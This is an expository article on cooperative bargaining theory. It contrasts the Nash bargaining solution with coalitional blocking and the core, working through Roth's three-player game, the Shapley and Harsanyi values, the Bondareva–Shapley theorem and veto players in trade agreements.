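# Subcoalitions, the core and the limits of pure bargaining among many parties

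## Bargaining by unanimity and games in which groups can act

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how parties with partly opposed interests divide the gains from an agreement. In its best-known model, the pure bargaining problem, either every party agrees or every party gets what it would have had without a deal. For two parties, that covers all the cases. With three or more, some of them may be able to leave together and make a smaller agreement. A separate model, the coalitional game, starts from what each such group could secure. The two models can give different results for the same negotiation, because two of the parties may do better by making their own agreement than by accepting a division that looks fair when everyone must consent.

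### Agreement by everyone or by no one

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) worked out the pure model for two people. He described each possible agreement by a pair of numbers, the two bargainers' utilities. Utility here is a scale of preference on which a coin toss between two outcomes is halfway between them.

For n parties the model has two parts. The feasible set F contains every list of payoffs (x₁, …, xₙ) that the parties could reach by some joint agreement, including agreements to draw lots. The disagreement point d = (d₁, …, dₙ) lists what each party gets if they agree on nothing. The Nash solution is the outcome in F that leaves nobody below d and makes the product of the parties' gains as large as possible:

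(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

Suppose three parties can share 12 units of money and value every unit equally. Without a deal, the first would have 3 units and the others nothing, so a deal creates 9 units of gain. The product of the three gains is largest when they are equal, which gives payoffs of 6, 3 and 3 and a product of 27. An equal division of 4 each would mean gains of 1, 4 and 4, with a product of only 16. The first party therefore receives more than the others because of its better fallback, even though the deal means that the fallback is never used.

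Four axioms single out this product. Efficiency means that the parties do not settle on an outcome if another would give all of them more. Symmetry, which Nash read as equal bargaining skill, means that parties in interchangeable positions gain the same amount. Invariance means that changing the zero or the units of one party's utility scale does not change the agreement. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that if the parties would choose an outcome from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

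The proof starts from the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains and rescales each party's utility so that everyone's gain there equals 1. No feasible outcome can then have gains totaling more than n. If one did, the parties could hold a lottery that gave it a small probability and (1, …, 1) the rest, and the product would rise above its maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside the larger, symmetric set of all outcomes whose gains total at most n. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, …, 1) the solution of that larger set, and by independence it is also the solution of the original set. Nash gave this argument for two people, and Vohra and Ray (2025) note in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* that it extends easily to any number.

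### The groups left out

The mathematics extends easily to n people, but the description of bargaining behind it may not. In the games Alvin Roth studies in *Axiomatic Models of Bargaining* (1979), each player can veto any outcome except the disagreement outcome. Roth studied them because many negotiations, particularly those between two bargainers, work roughly this way, and because such games are components of more complicated processes. But Hart points out in *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining* that the direct extension allows only unanimous agreement or complete disagreement, while groups of more than one but fewer than all may play an essential part.

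Among n parties there are 2ⁿ − n − 2 such groups, which is the total of 2ⁿ possible groups minus the empty group, the n single parties and the group of everyone. Two parties have none, so Nash's own case loses nothing by ignoring them. Three parties have 3, four have 10, and ten have 1,012. Most of these groups may have no joint project worth leaving for, but one that does is enough to upset a bargain.

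### Coalitional games, blocking and the core

A coalition is any group of parties that can act together. The grand coalition contains all the parties, and a subcoalition contains some but not all. A coalitional game describes what each coalition S can secure for its members by acting alone. This is called the coalition's stand-alone payoff.

In the simplest version, that payoff is one number, v(S), which the members can divide however they like. Game theorists call this transferable utility. The handbook chapter *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games* distinguishes two assumptions behind it. The rules must permit side payments, and each party's utility must be of a kind that such payments can transfer to another party. Firms that pay each other in cash come close to meeting both. If either assumption fails, the game has non-transferable utility. The stand-alone payoff is then a set, V(S),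 instead of a single number. The set contains every list of payoffs, one per member, that the coalition could bring about.

A coalition blocks an outcome if it can give every one of its members more by acting alone. With transferable utility, S can block whenever its members' payoffs add up to less than v(S), since they can share the difference (Manea 2016, *Cooperative Games*, lecture slides). With non-transferable utility, S can block if V(S) contains a list of payoffs that gives each member more. The core is the set of feasible outcomes that no coalition blocks. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann 1961) describes it as the outcomes from which there is "no tendency to move away". Single parties count as coalitions, so a core outcome gives each party at least what it could get alone. The grand coalition of all parties also counts, so no feasible outcome can give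 every party more than a core outcome does.

Suppose that in the 12-unit example the second and third parties could earn 8 units by themselves. The Nash solution gives them only 3 each, so they block it, for instance by leaving and taking 4 each. The core now consists of the divisions that give those two at least 8 between them and the first party at least its 3, so the first party gets between 3 and 4. Equal division, which did badly on the Nash product, is in the core.

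The result reverses if the second and third parties can still produce 8 units of benefit by leaving, but only as 6 for one and 2 for the other, with no way to pay each other. The party that would get 2 already has 3, so it will not leave, and the Nash solution survives even though the total is the same as before. For agreements about rules, where much of the benefit cannot change hands, whether the parties can transfer benefits may matter as much as the size of the gain.

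A core can also turn out to be empty, so that some coalition blocks every possible outcome.

In a game among many parties, what a coalition can secure on its own may depend on how everyone else responds, so its stand-alone payoff rests on an assumption about their behaviour. Nash avoided this problem for his two bargainers by assuming that neither could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Aumann considered two definitions of what a coalition can secure. Under the first, the coalition must have a joint plan that delivers the payoff whatever the outsiders do. Under the second, it is enough that the outsiders have no plan that would prevent the payoff. Both definitions assume the worst about the outsiders, and critics have long objected that outsiders will often not carry out a punishment that hurts themselves. If the critics are right, groups can expect more from leaving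 than these definitions imply, and they can block more agreements.

### Why everything efficient is stable in the pure model

A pure bargaining problem is a special kind of coalitional game. In *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues define it as a game in which the grand coalition can achieve any payoffs in the feasible set F, while V(S), the set of payoffs available to a smaller coalition S, contains only payoffs at or below its members' disagreement payoffs. Two parties who leave together therefore get no more than they would alone. Vohra and Ray call such subcoalitions "ineffective".

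Every efficient outcome that gives each party at least its disagreement payoff is therefore in the core. A subcoalition cannot block such an outcome, because it can offer its members no more than their entries in d, and they already have at least that much. The grand coalition cannot block it either, because the outcome is efficient and so no feasible alternative gives everyone more. In the example with 12 units and no outside projects, the core includes the outcome that gives all 12 to the first party.

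So the Nash solution of a pure bargaining problem is always in the core, and so is almost any other outcome. This doesn't show that groups would stay, because the analyst has already assumed that they gain nothing extra by leaving. Once groups can gain by leaving, the Nash solution is no longer guaranteed to be in the core. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of compromise among agents with different values, found that the Nash solution is sometimes not stable against coalitions. Treutlein treats this as a serious problem for choosing a compromise, since participants would plausibly prefer a deal within a smaller group if it gave them more, and would then have the difficult task of working out which group to form.

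### The joint-bargaining paradox

Leaving groups out also distorts what the pure model implies about blocs that stay in the negotiation. If three parties with nothing to fall back on split one unit of money, each gets 1/3 by symmetry. If two of them merge and bargain as one, the two remaining bargainers get 1/2 each, which leaves the merged parties with 1/4 apiece. The merger therefore hurts the parties who merged and raises the third party's share from 1/3 to 1/2. John Harsanyi described this joint-bargaining paradox in 1977.

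The same loss occurs with more than three parties. If k of n parties merge, n − k + 1 bargainers remain, and each member of the bloc gets 1/[k(n − k + 1)] instead of 1/n. The new denominator exceeds n by (k − 1)(n − k), which is positive for any bloc that has at least two members and leaves someone out. If five of ten parties merged, each of the five would see its share fall from 1/10 to 1/30.

That is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of workers who form unions or firms that form cartels, presumably in the hope of better terms. One explanation, which Vidal-Puga (2005) takes up in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, is that parties who merge trade several "rights to talk" for one, which helps the outsiders. He built a bargaining procedure in which a bloc's chance of making the proposal grows with its membership. In the split of one unit, his formula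 gives each party 1/3 again, merged or not. He also tried it on a three-player economy from earlier work, in which two of the players could each expect 109/96 when bargaining separately, 108/96 as a bloc with one right to talk, and 112/96 as a bloc that kept both.

Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* argues that a coalition's effect on bargaining depends on what it is able to do. The paradox arises only if members can no longer act individually once they have joined. In Imai's example, one party's utility is proportional to money, while the other two have square-root utility, so each extra bit of money means less to them. The Nash solution gives the first party 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. If the two send one representative with the same square-root utility, their joint share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But they could instead sign a contract that pays one of them an amount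 proportional to the square of the pair's winnings and requires that member's consent to any offer. That member's utility is then proportional to the joint winnings, which makes them a much tougher negotiator. In Imai's bargaining procedure, the pair's share rises to 2/3, provided the parties lose little by delay. A bloc can therefore gain in pure bargaining if its internal contract is binding and designed well enough.

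Real blocs usually gain their strength from what they can secure without the other parties. Imai remarks that the common intuition in favour of collusion tends to come from situations that are not pure bargaining, and Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, show that forming a coalition can be profitable in such situations. Suppose that, in the three-party split, the two who merge could secure an amount *a* by themselves, and that this becomes their joint disagreement payoff. The Nash solution then gives the pair *a* plus half of what remains, or (1 + *a*)/2. Before merging they had 2/3 together. Merging therefore benefits them if *a* exceeds 1/3. With *a* = 0.6 the pair takes 0.8, or 0.4 each.

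The paradox should still be taken seriously, because a bloc may well weaken its members if it can do nothing without the others and gives up separate votes or voices to speak as one. Bergantiños and colleagues add that the paradox matters less where parties cannot leave their blocs, as when countries, viewed as coalitions of local governments, bargain over greenhouse gas emissions. Predicting what a bloc will gain requires knowing what it could do alone, which the pure model does not include.

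### How the two models grew apart

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put coalitions at the centre of their theory of games with many players in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Nash complained that this theory did not determine what the opportunity to play a game was worth to each player, except when two players had directly opposed interests. He wanted a number for each player, and in 1950 he found one for each of two bargainers.

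Francis Edgeworth had the idea of the core in 1881, in his work on exchange, and von Neumann and Morgenstern already used it. *An Outline of the History of Game Theory* credits its development as a general solution to a 1952 research memorandum by Lloyd Shapley at the RAND Corporation and to Donald Gillies's 1953 Princeton thesis, while Aumann credits Gillies with the first explicit definition. That definition required side payments and transferable utility. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments* (Aumann and Peleg, 1960) extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to games without them. Aumann did the same for the core a year later and credited Peleg with a share in the basic ideas.

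Combining Nash's approach with the coalitional one took much longer. Harsanyi, Shapley and Guillermo Owen proposed solutions for coalitional games that agree with Nash's when there are two players, but Hart notes that none of these solutions had a set of axioms that determined it, as Nash's did, until work published in 1985. In 2025 Vohra and Ray described an entire applied literature as still confined to agreements in which only individuals, not groups, threaten to walk away.

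The same gap exists when many states or companies jointly write a constraint set for AI, a list of things that AI systems or their developers may not do. The list could take the form of a treaty, voluntary limits or a formal specification that a system must provably satisfy. All of the parties may have to consent to the text, yet a few with enough computing power, talent and customers might be able to operate under looser rules of their own. Whether the shared constraint set would hold then depends on what those few could secure together and how the others would respond.

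## Roth's three-player game, in which two players can reject the Nash bargain

In 1980 Alvin Roth published a game in which the Nash solution gives three players 1/3 each, although two of them could get 1/2 each, their favourite outcome, without the third. The example started a dispute with Robert Aumann, which lasted until 1986, over what bargaining theorists should recommend in such cases.

### The game and its Nash solution

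The game comes from Roth's *Values for Games without Sidepayments* (1980). A player alone gets nothing. Players 1 and 2 together can get 1/2 each. If player 3 pairs with either of them, player 3 gets 1 − p and the partner gets p, where p is a fixed number below 1/2. The members of a pair cannot pay each other, so player 3 cannot increase the partner's share. All three together can hold any lottery over the three pairs, and the player left out of the winning pair gets 0.

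If p is 0.2, for example, player 3 gets 0.8 from a partnership and the partner gets 0.2. Players 1 and 2 would much rather partner with each other.

To find the Nash solution, start from the disagreement point (0, 0, 0). The payoffs in each pairing add up to 1, so the expected payoffs from any lottery also add up to 1. Let u be player 3's expected payoff. Players 1 and 2 then have 1 − u between them, and the product of their payoffs is largest when each gets half of that. The Nash product is therefore

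((1 − u)/2)² × u

Its derivative is (1 − u)(1 − 3u)/4, which is positive for u below 1/3 and negative between 1/3 and 1, so the maximum is at u = 1/3 and the Nash solution is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

For every p from 0 up to 1/2, there is a lottery with these expected payoffs. When p is 0.2, the lottery selects the pair of players 1 and 2 with probability 7/12 and each pair containing player 3 with probability 5/24.

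Players 1 and 2 block this outcome, since they can get 1/2 each instead of 1/3. They would also have a reason to break the agreement after the draw. If the lottery selected players 1 and 3, player 1 would get p and player 2 would get nothing, and both would still prefer to pair up.

Players 1 and 2 can each get at most 1/2, and only if their pair is certain to form. Any other lottery gives both of them less than 1/2, so together they block it. No group can block (1/2, 1/2, 0), because player 3 gets nothing alone and every other group includes player 1 or player 2, who cannot do better. The core is therefore the single point (1/2, 1/2, 0).

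### The Shapley value

A core may contain many outcomes or none. Game theorists have also looked for a *value*, a rule that gives one list of payoffs summarising what all the coalitions can do. Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known one in 1953, for games with transferable utility.

Imagine that the players join the grand coalition one at a time, and that each receives whatever their arrival adds to the coalition's total. The Shapley value of a player is the average of this amount over all n! possible orders of arrival:

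φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(those before i, together with i) − v(those before i)]

In the earlier example, three parties can share 12 units, the first has 3 alone, and the second and third can earn 8 as a pair. If the first party gains nothing from pairing with just one of the others, it adds 3 when it arrives first or second and 4 when it arrives last. Its Shapley value, the average over the three equally likely positions, is therefore 10/3. The other two get 13/3 each. These payoffs are in the core, but Shapley values are not always.

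This formula is also the only one that satisfies four axioms, as Hart explains in *Advances in Value Theory* (1990). The payoffs add up to the grand coalition's total, identical players get equal payoffs, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and the value of the sum of two games is the sum of their values. H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the last two can be replaced by the condition that a player's value depends only on what that player adds to each coalition.

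### Three ways to do without transfers

Without transferable utility, a coalition has no single total for a newcomer to add to. In 1969, Shapley addressed this by temporarily allowing transfers. His method, described in Aumann's *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1983), assigns each player a positive weight and treats the weights as rates at which the players could exchange utility. It then gives each coalition the largest weighted total that the coalition can reach, and computes the ordinary Shapley value of the resulting game. If the players can achieve those payoffs without transfers, the payoffs are a Shapley value of the original game.

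Equal weights work in Roth's game. Players 1 and 2 have a total of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the grand coalition also has 1. Each pair with player 3 has p + (1 − p) = 1, so p drops out when the payoffs are added. Whoever arrives second adds the whole unit, and each player arrives second in two of the six orders, so the value is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The three players can reach it with the lottery described above.

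John Harsanyi proposed a different extension in 1959 and 1963, which works upwards from the smallest coalitions. *The Harsanyi Value* (Hart, 1994) gives the exact definition. Each coalition gives its members a dividend on top of those they receive from smaller coalitions inside it. With equal weights, every member receives the same dividend from a coalition, set so that the members' payoffs reach the limit of what the coalition can achieve.

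The calculation for Roth's game has three steps:

1. Single players can get nothing, so their dividends are 0.
2. Players 1 and 2 can pay themselves 1/2 each. A pair containing player 3 can pay only p each, because the partner cannot get more than p and the two dividends must be equal.
3. Players 1 and 2 have now each collected 1/2 + p, and player 3 has collected 2p. That adds up to 1 + 4p, but the grand coalition has only 1. Its own dividend is therefore −4p/3 for each player.

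The result is 1/2 − p/3 each for players 1 and 2 and 2p/3 for player 3. The payoffs here depend heavily on p, with player 3 getting almost nothing when p is small and close to 1/3 when p is close to 1/2.

A third extension is the consistent value of Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen. Hart (2004), in *A Comparison of Non-Transferable Utility Values*, compared it with the values of Shapley and Harsanyi in a simple example. In Roth's game, it amounts to choosing one player at random to drop out with nothing, while the other two take what they can get as a pair. Each pair then forms with probability 1/3, and player 3 gets 2(1 − p)/3.

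| | Players 1 and 2, each | Player 3 | Payoffs if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Core | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Shapley value, extended | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Harsanyi value | 1/2 − p/3 | 2p/3 | 0.433, 0.433, 0.133 |
| Consistent value | 1/6 + p/3 | 2(1 − p)/3 | 0.233, 0.233, 0.533 |

All three values agree with Shapley's original formula when utility is transferable. In this game, the payoff they give player 3 ranges from about an eighth to over a half. Players 1 and 2 would block all three whenever p is above 0.

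### Roth's objection

Roth argued that (1/2, 1/2, 0) is the only reasonable outcome. Players 1 and 2 each prefer it to any other possible outcome and can bring it about without player 3's consent, so they have nothing to bargain over with each other or with player 3. He concluded that both Shapley's and Harsanyi's values could give results inconsistent with rational play. That same year, Wayne Shafer published examples that raised similar doubts about values in exchange economies.

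The objection would fail if player 3 could make side payments. Player 3 could then offer player 1 a share of 0.6 and keep 0.4, player 2 could make a counteroffer, and no pair would be the obvious one to form. Without side payments, player 3 can offer at most p. Shapley's method gives player 3 a third because it treats the two situations alike.

Harsanyi answered in a one-page note, *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"* (1980). He argued that cooperative solution concepts in general often run into such difficulties, and that the best remedy was to model the bargaining explicitly as a noncooperative game.

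In *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, Hart (1985) noted that the ensuing argument had dealt almost entirely with Shapley's extension. He worked out Harsanyi's solution for Roth's and Shafer's examples and reported that the difficulties "disappear". That seems overstated for Roth's game. Harsanyi's solution rightly gives player 3 less as p falls, but it still gives player 3 something that players 1 and 2 have no need to give up.

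### Aumann's reply, and the order of negotiation it needs

Aumann defended the equal division in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985). He argued that players 1 and 2 would both do best together, but each may fear that the other will join player 3 first. A player left alone gets nothing, so it may be sensible to settle for p while it is on offer.

Whether this fear is reasonable depends on who can talk to whom, and when. Suppose the pairs meet in an order everyone knows, talks stop as soon as one pair agrees, and players 1 and 2 are sure to meet if nobody has agreed before their turn. They will agree when they meet, since neither can get more than 1/2. Both know this in advance, so they turn player 3 down even if player 3 speaks to each of them first, and player 3 gets nothing.

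Aumann's reply therefore works only if there is some doubt about whether players 1 and 2 will get to meet. Suppose player 3 makes an offer to player 1, who thinks that player 2 will still be available with probability q. Waiting is worth q/2 to player 1 and accepting is worth p, so player 1 should accept if q is less than 2p. If p = 0.2, player 1 should wait if q is above 40%. If p = 0.45, q has to be above 90%, so a small doubt is enough to make player 1 accept.

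Doubts like these can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose that a randomly chosen pair meets in each round until two players agree, and that delay doesn't reduce the payoffs. If player 2 will accept player 3's offer, a player 1 who keeps refusing has an even chance of meeting player 2 before player 3 does, for an expected payoff of 1/4. Player 1 therefore does better by accepting if p is above 1/4. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so both accept whenever player 3 meets them, as each expected of the other. But if each expects the other to refuse, both refuse and end up with 1/2 each. A single conversation in which they promise to wait for each other would probably be enough to produce this outcome, since neither would gain by breaking the promise.

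Players 1 and 2 are in a worse position if a refusal can end the talks. At p = 0.45, a 4% risk that the talks end after each refusal makes it rational for either of them to accept player 3's offer, even if the other is certain to hold out. At p = 0.2, the risk would have to be above one in three.

So Aumann had a point, mainly about games in which p is close to 1/2 and players 1 and 2 find it hard to reach each other. His argument explains why player 3 might get something, but it is a much weaker explanation of why player 3 should get exactly 1/3 whatever p is. In the random meetings, if players 1 and 2 each fear being left alone, player 3's expected payoff is 2(1 − p)/3, which is more than 1/3 for every p below 1/2. If p is 0, a player who joins player 3 gets the same as one who is left alone, so fear gives no reason to accept, yet the extended Shapley value is still 1/3 each.

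### Compromise or prediction

Another defence is to read the value as a reasonable compromise, or as an arbitrator's decision, given what all the players and coalitions could do, and not as a prediction of who would leave. Aumann suggested this reading and contrasted the value with a core point, which is meant to be stable. Players 1 and 2's ability to block the equal division is then no objection, because an arbitrator may still think that player 3 deserves something.

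Aumann supported the reading with axioms that single out Shapley's extension. One was Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which he illustrated with a committee that had chosen a speaker for a symposium. Aumann remembered that one of the rejected candidates could not have come, and he suggested reopening the discussion. The other members, all eminent theorists, found the suggestion absurd. But he found that this axiom matters less here than in Nash's theory.

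Conditional additivity is the axiom that matters for Roth's game. Under this axiom, if two games each have a reasonable compromise, and the sum of those compromises is efficient in the combined game, then that sum is a reasonable compromise there. Aumann's proof uses the axiom to add a game in which the players can transfer utility freely but have nothing to divide. Adding this game to Roth's would let player 3 share the 1 − p with a partner. An outcome whose payoffs add up to 1 is still efficient afterwards, so by the axiom, any compromise based on equal weights must remain one once side payments are possible. Every pair can then divide a full unit as it likes, so the three players are in identical positions and each gets 1/3.

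Aumann's theorem covers only games in which the grand coalition's feasible set has no corners, and Roth's has some. But the step still shows that a defender of the equal division has to accept that the ability to make side payments should not change the compromise. Anyone who agrees with Roth should reject that, because player 3 in his game lacks this ability.

Harsanyi's value satisfies formally identical axioms, but they apply to a list that includes payoffs for every coalition. In his solution, players 1 and 3 get p each as a pair. These payoffs stop being efficient for them once they can make transfers, so the axiom no longer forces the two games to have the same answer. Hart concluded that the grand coalition is more prominent in Shapley's extension, while in Harsanyi's the intermediate coalitions matter as much as the grand coalition. He conjectured that Shapley's might be better suited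 to games with many players.

### What the exchange settled

Roth was already answering Aumann in a November 1981 working paper, *Some further thoughts on the NTU value and related matters*, years before most of the argument was printed. He maintained his objection in his published reply, *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value: A Reply to Aumann* (1986), and Aumann's rejoinder (1986) followed it in the same issue of *Econometrica*. A few years later, Hart wrote that the truth, if there was such a thing, lay "somewhere in between". He thought the debate had perhaps helped bring about the axioms for both values.

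Those axioms clarified the assumptions behind each value, but they did not settle which outcome is right for this game. Roth had the better case on the narrower question of whether players 1 and 2 would stay in a three-way agreement, as long as the two can talk and can count on each other to wait. More recent work by Vohra and Ray builds the possibility that a subcoalition leaves into the bargaining solution itself, by maximising the Nash product only over outcomes that no subcoalition blocks. In Roth's game the only such outcome is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which gives player 3 nothing.

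## One unit among three parties when any two can act

Roth's game has an outcome that no coalition blocks, but some games have none. In one example from Vohra and Ray, three parties can produce 1 unit together, any two can produce 0.8 without the third, and a single party produces nothing. Each coalition can divide its total however it likes.

The Nash solution ignores the pairs and gives each party 1/3. Any two parties then have 2/3 between them when they could have 0.8, so every pair blocks it. Unequal divisions fail too. In a core outcome, each pair would have to receive at least 0.8:

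x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.8

x₁ + x₃ ≥ 0.8

x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0.8

Each party appears in two of these conditions, so adding the conditions gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 2.4. A stable division would need a total of at least 1.2, but the parties have only 1. The core is therefore empty, even though the three-way agreement produces 0.2 more than any pair could.

### A cycle of offers

Here is one way the talks could go if the parties start from equal division:

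| Round | Who agrees | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All three | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

From round 2 on, the party left out offers one of the others a larger share than it currently has, and both members of the new pair gain. After round 4, party 3 is left out again and can start another round.

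Going back to a three-way agreement doesn't stop the cycle. After round 4, all three could gain by sharing the missing 0.2, for instance by moving to (0.35, 0.55, 0.1). But parties 1 and 3 would then have only 0.45 between them, and they could get 0.8 by leaving together. In any division of 1 unit, the two smallest shares add up to at most 2/3, so the parties who hold them can gain at least 2/15 between them by leaving.

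Real talks would end at some point, perhaps because of a deadline. The parties might also look ahead. Party 1 gains 0.1 by changing partners in round 2 but has nothing one round later, so it might have done better to keep its partner. The core does not account for such foresight, since a coalition can block whenever its members would gain immediately. Vohra and Ray restrict a pair to the equal split it would itself agree on, and under that restriction (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) survives.

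### Balanced families

Adding the three conditions worked because the pairs cover every party equally often. A family of coalitions is *balanced* if we can give each coalition a positive weight so that, for every party, the weights of the coalitions containing that party add up to 1. The three pairs are balanced with weights of 1/2. Any division of the parties into separate coalitions is also balanced, with weights of 1.

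Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2025), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, give a less obvious example with four parties. Party 1 forms a pair with each of the other three, and each pair has weight 1/3. Those three also form a coalition together, with weight 2/3.

The core is empty if, for at least one family, the sum of each coalition's stand-alone payoff times its weight is greater than v(N), the grand coalition's total. For the pairs in the first game, the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2. In the four-party family, the weights add up to 5/3, so the core is empty if each of those coalitions can secure more than 3/5 of the total.

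The weights can be thought of as shares of working time. In *On Scarf's theorem for generalized cooperative games*, Bludov and Musin (2025) describe a drummer, a soloist and a pianist who could earn 2, 3 and 4 alone. The drummer and soloist could earn 8 as a duo, the drummer and pianist 9, and the soloist and pianist 10. If each duo worked half the time, all three musicians would be fully employed and would earn 13.5 in total. If the trio can earn 15, which is more than this total, the core contains the division (3, 5, 7). The core is empty if the trio can earn only 11.

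By the same reasoning, the three parties in the first game would do better to work in rotating pairs, for a total of 1.2, if pairs could work part-time. Musicians can do this, as can states that belong to several overlapping agreements, but two firms that have merged can't. In that case the 1.2 is only a test of stability, not a total the parties could actually get.

### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

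Conversely, if no balanced family gives a sum above v(N), the core is not empty. Olga Bondareva proved this in 1963, and Shapley (1967) proved it independently in *On balanced sets and cores*. The result follows from linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear conditions.

A sponsor who wanted to keep all the parties together as cheaply as possible would choose payoffs x₁, …, xₙ that give every subcoalition S at least v(S) and have the smallest possible total. If this total is no more than v(N), the parties can afford it themselves and give any remainder to anyone, so the core is not empty. Otherwise, the core is empty.

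Write x(S) for the total that the members of S receive and w(S) for the weight of S in a balanced family. Then:

sum of w(S) × v(S) ≤ sum of w(S) × x(S) = x₁ + … + xₙ

The first step holds because each coalition S receives at least v(S). The second holds because the weights on the coalitions containing any given party add up to 1. So if a core outcome exists, v(N) is at least as large as the weighted sum for every balanced family, and a single balanced family with a sum above v(N) rules out a core outcome.

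The converse follows from the coalitions that receive exactly v(S) under the smallest budget. Any small change in the payoffs that lowers the total must give one of these coalitions too little, since otherwise a smaller budget would work. Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, then implies that some of these coalitions form a balanced family. Because each of them receives exactly v(S), the inequality above becomes an equality, and the family's weighted sum equals the budget. So if no balanced family has a sum above v(N), the budget can't be above v(N) either. In the first game, the smallest budget gives each party 0.4, and the pairs are the coalitions that receive exactly what they could secure.

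The theorem requires checking only *minimal* balanced families, which contain no smaller balanced family. With three parties this leaves five conditions:

- The three single parties' payoffs must not add up to more than v(N).
- For each of the three pairs, the payoffs of the pair and of the remaining party must not add up to more than v(N).
- Half the sum of the three pairs' payoffs must not be more than v(N).

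The first game meets the first four conditions and fails the fifth. Comparing the full agreement only with ways of splitting the parties into separate groups would therefore reveal no problem. The number of minimal families grows quickly with the number of parties. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues generated all of them for up to seven parties, and the list for each number of parties works for every game of that size.

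### When the parties are interchangeable

The test for a non-empty core is much simpler when a coalition's payoff depends only on its size. If v(s) is the total that s parties can secure together, and there are n parties in all, the core is non-empty exactly when v(s)/s is never greater than v(n)/n, that is, when no smaller group can secure more per member than the whole group can.

If a division is in the core, so is every division made by swapping the parties' shares. The average of all these divisions is equal division, which must also be in the core. So if equal division is not in the core, no division is. In the first game, equal division gives each party 1/3, but a pair acting alone can get 0.4 per member, so the core is empty.

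Now suppose any majority of n parties can secure a share *a* of the total, while smaller groups can secure nothing. The smallest majority gets the most per member, so the core is empty when *a* is greater than that majority's fraction of the membership. For odd n, this fraction is 1/2 + 1/(2n), which is 2/3 with three parties, 60% with five, about 56% with nine and about 50.5% with 101. For even n, it is 1/2 + 1/n, which is 75% with four parties and 51% with a hundred.

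Large groups that let a bare majority act are therefore much easier to destabilise, at least if the majority can still secure a fixed share of the total. A higher quorum makes a group harder to destabilise. If it takes eight of ten parties to act, equal division fails only if those eight can secure more than 80% of the total.

The core is also guaranteed to be non-empty if each party adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. Games that meet this condition are called convex. Shapley proved the result, and *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009) notes that a game can have a non-empty core without being convex. The first game is not convex, because the second party to join adds 0.8 and the third only 0.2. If pairs could secure 0.6, the game would still not be convex, because the second party would add 0.6 and the third 0.4, but equal division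 would be stable.

### Veto players

In some games, a coalition either wins everything or gets nothing. For example, any two of three parties might control the whole unit. A *veto player* is a party that belongs to every winning coalition. If adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, such a game has a non-empty core exactly when it has a veto player.

A party without a veto must get nothing in the core, because the others can win without it and would otherwise take its share. If no party has a veto, every party must get nothing, but they have a unit to divide, so the core is empty. If some parties have a veto, any division of the unit among them is in the core, because every winning coalition contains all of them and so already has the whole unit.

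If party 1 is needed for every win but needs only one of the others, the core gives it the whole unit. Parties 2 and 3 can replace each other, so each will undercut the other until neither gets anything. The effect is weaker if a pair produces less than all three parties together. When party 1 can produce 0.8 with either partner and the other two can produce nothing without it, the core gives parties 2 and 3 at most 0.2 each and party 1 at least 0.6.

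### Trade agreements among 80 economies

*Links Are Not Enough* (Uchiyama, 2026) applies the veto rule to trade agreements. Bilateral agreements can contradict one another, as when three countries all accept each other's product certificates but a firm still needs a different test at each border. A three-party arrangement, which Uchiyama calls a check, can detect and correct the contradiction. The paper's "coherence gap" measures how strongly the checks would register the contradiction that is hardest to detect. If the gap is 0, there is at least one contradiction that none of the checks can detect.

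Uchiyama counted a treaty shared by three countries as a check. In 2022 the 80 economies had 1,771 bilateral links and 17,651 checked triples, but 76 independent kinds of contradiction still went undetected. Catching them all would take 76 more checks, which would raise the gap only to 0.0035. From there, all 80 economies together could raise it to 0.97.

In Uchiyama's game, a coalition wins one unit if checks among its own members can raise the gap to a given target. The core depends on how ambitious the target is:

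| Target for the gap | Veto players | Core |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.071 | None | Empty |
| Above 0.071 and up to 0.079 | Ukraine | Everything to Ukraine |
| 0.29 | Ten economies | Everything to the ten |
| 0.5 | 22 economies | Everything to the 22 |

When the target is modest, the other economies can reach it without any one economy, so however the gains are divided, some coalition can undercut the division. Only the division is unstable, though, and the target is still easy to reach.

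Size has little to do with who holds a veto. Without Germany or France, the others could still reach 0.97. Without Ukraine, they could reach only 0.071, because Ukraine's partners belong to separate blocs and no agreement that includes Ukraine joins those blocs together. The ten veto players at 0.29 include Costa Rica, Jordan and Kazakhstan as well as Japan and the United States. If the EU-28 economies added every possible check among themselves, the gap would stay at 0.0035, while a coalition of 27 mostly non-EU economies could raise it to 0.33.

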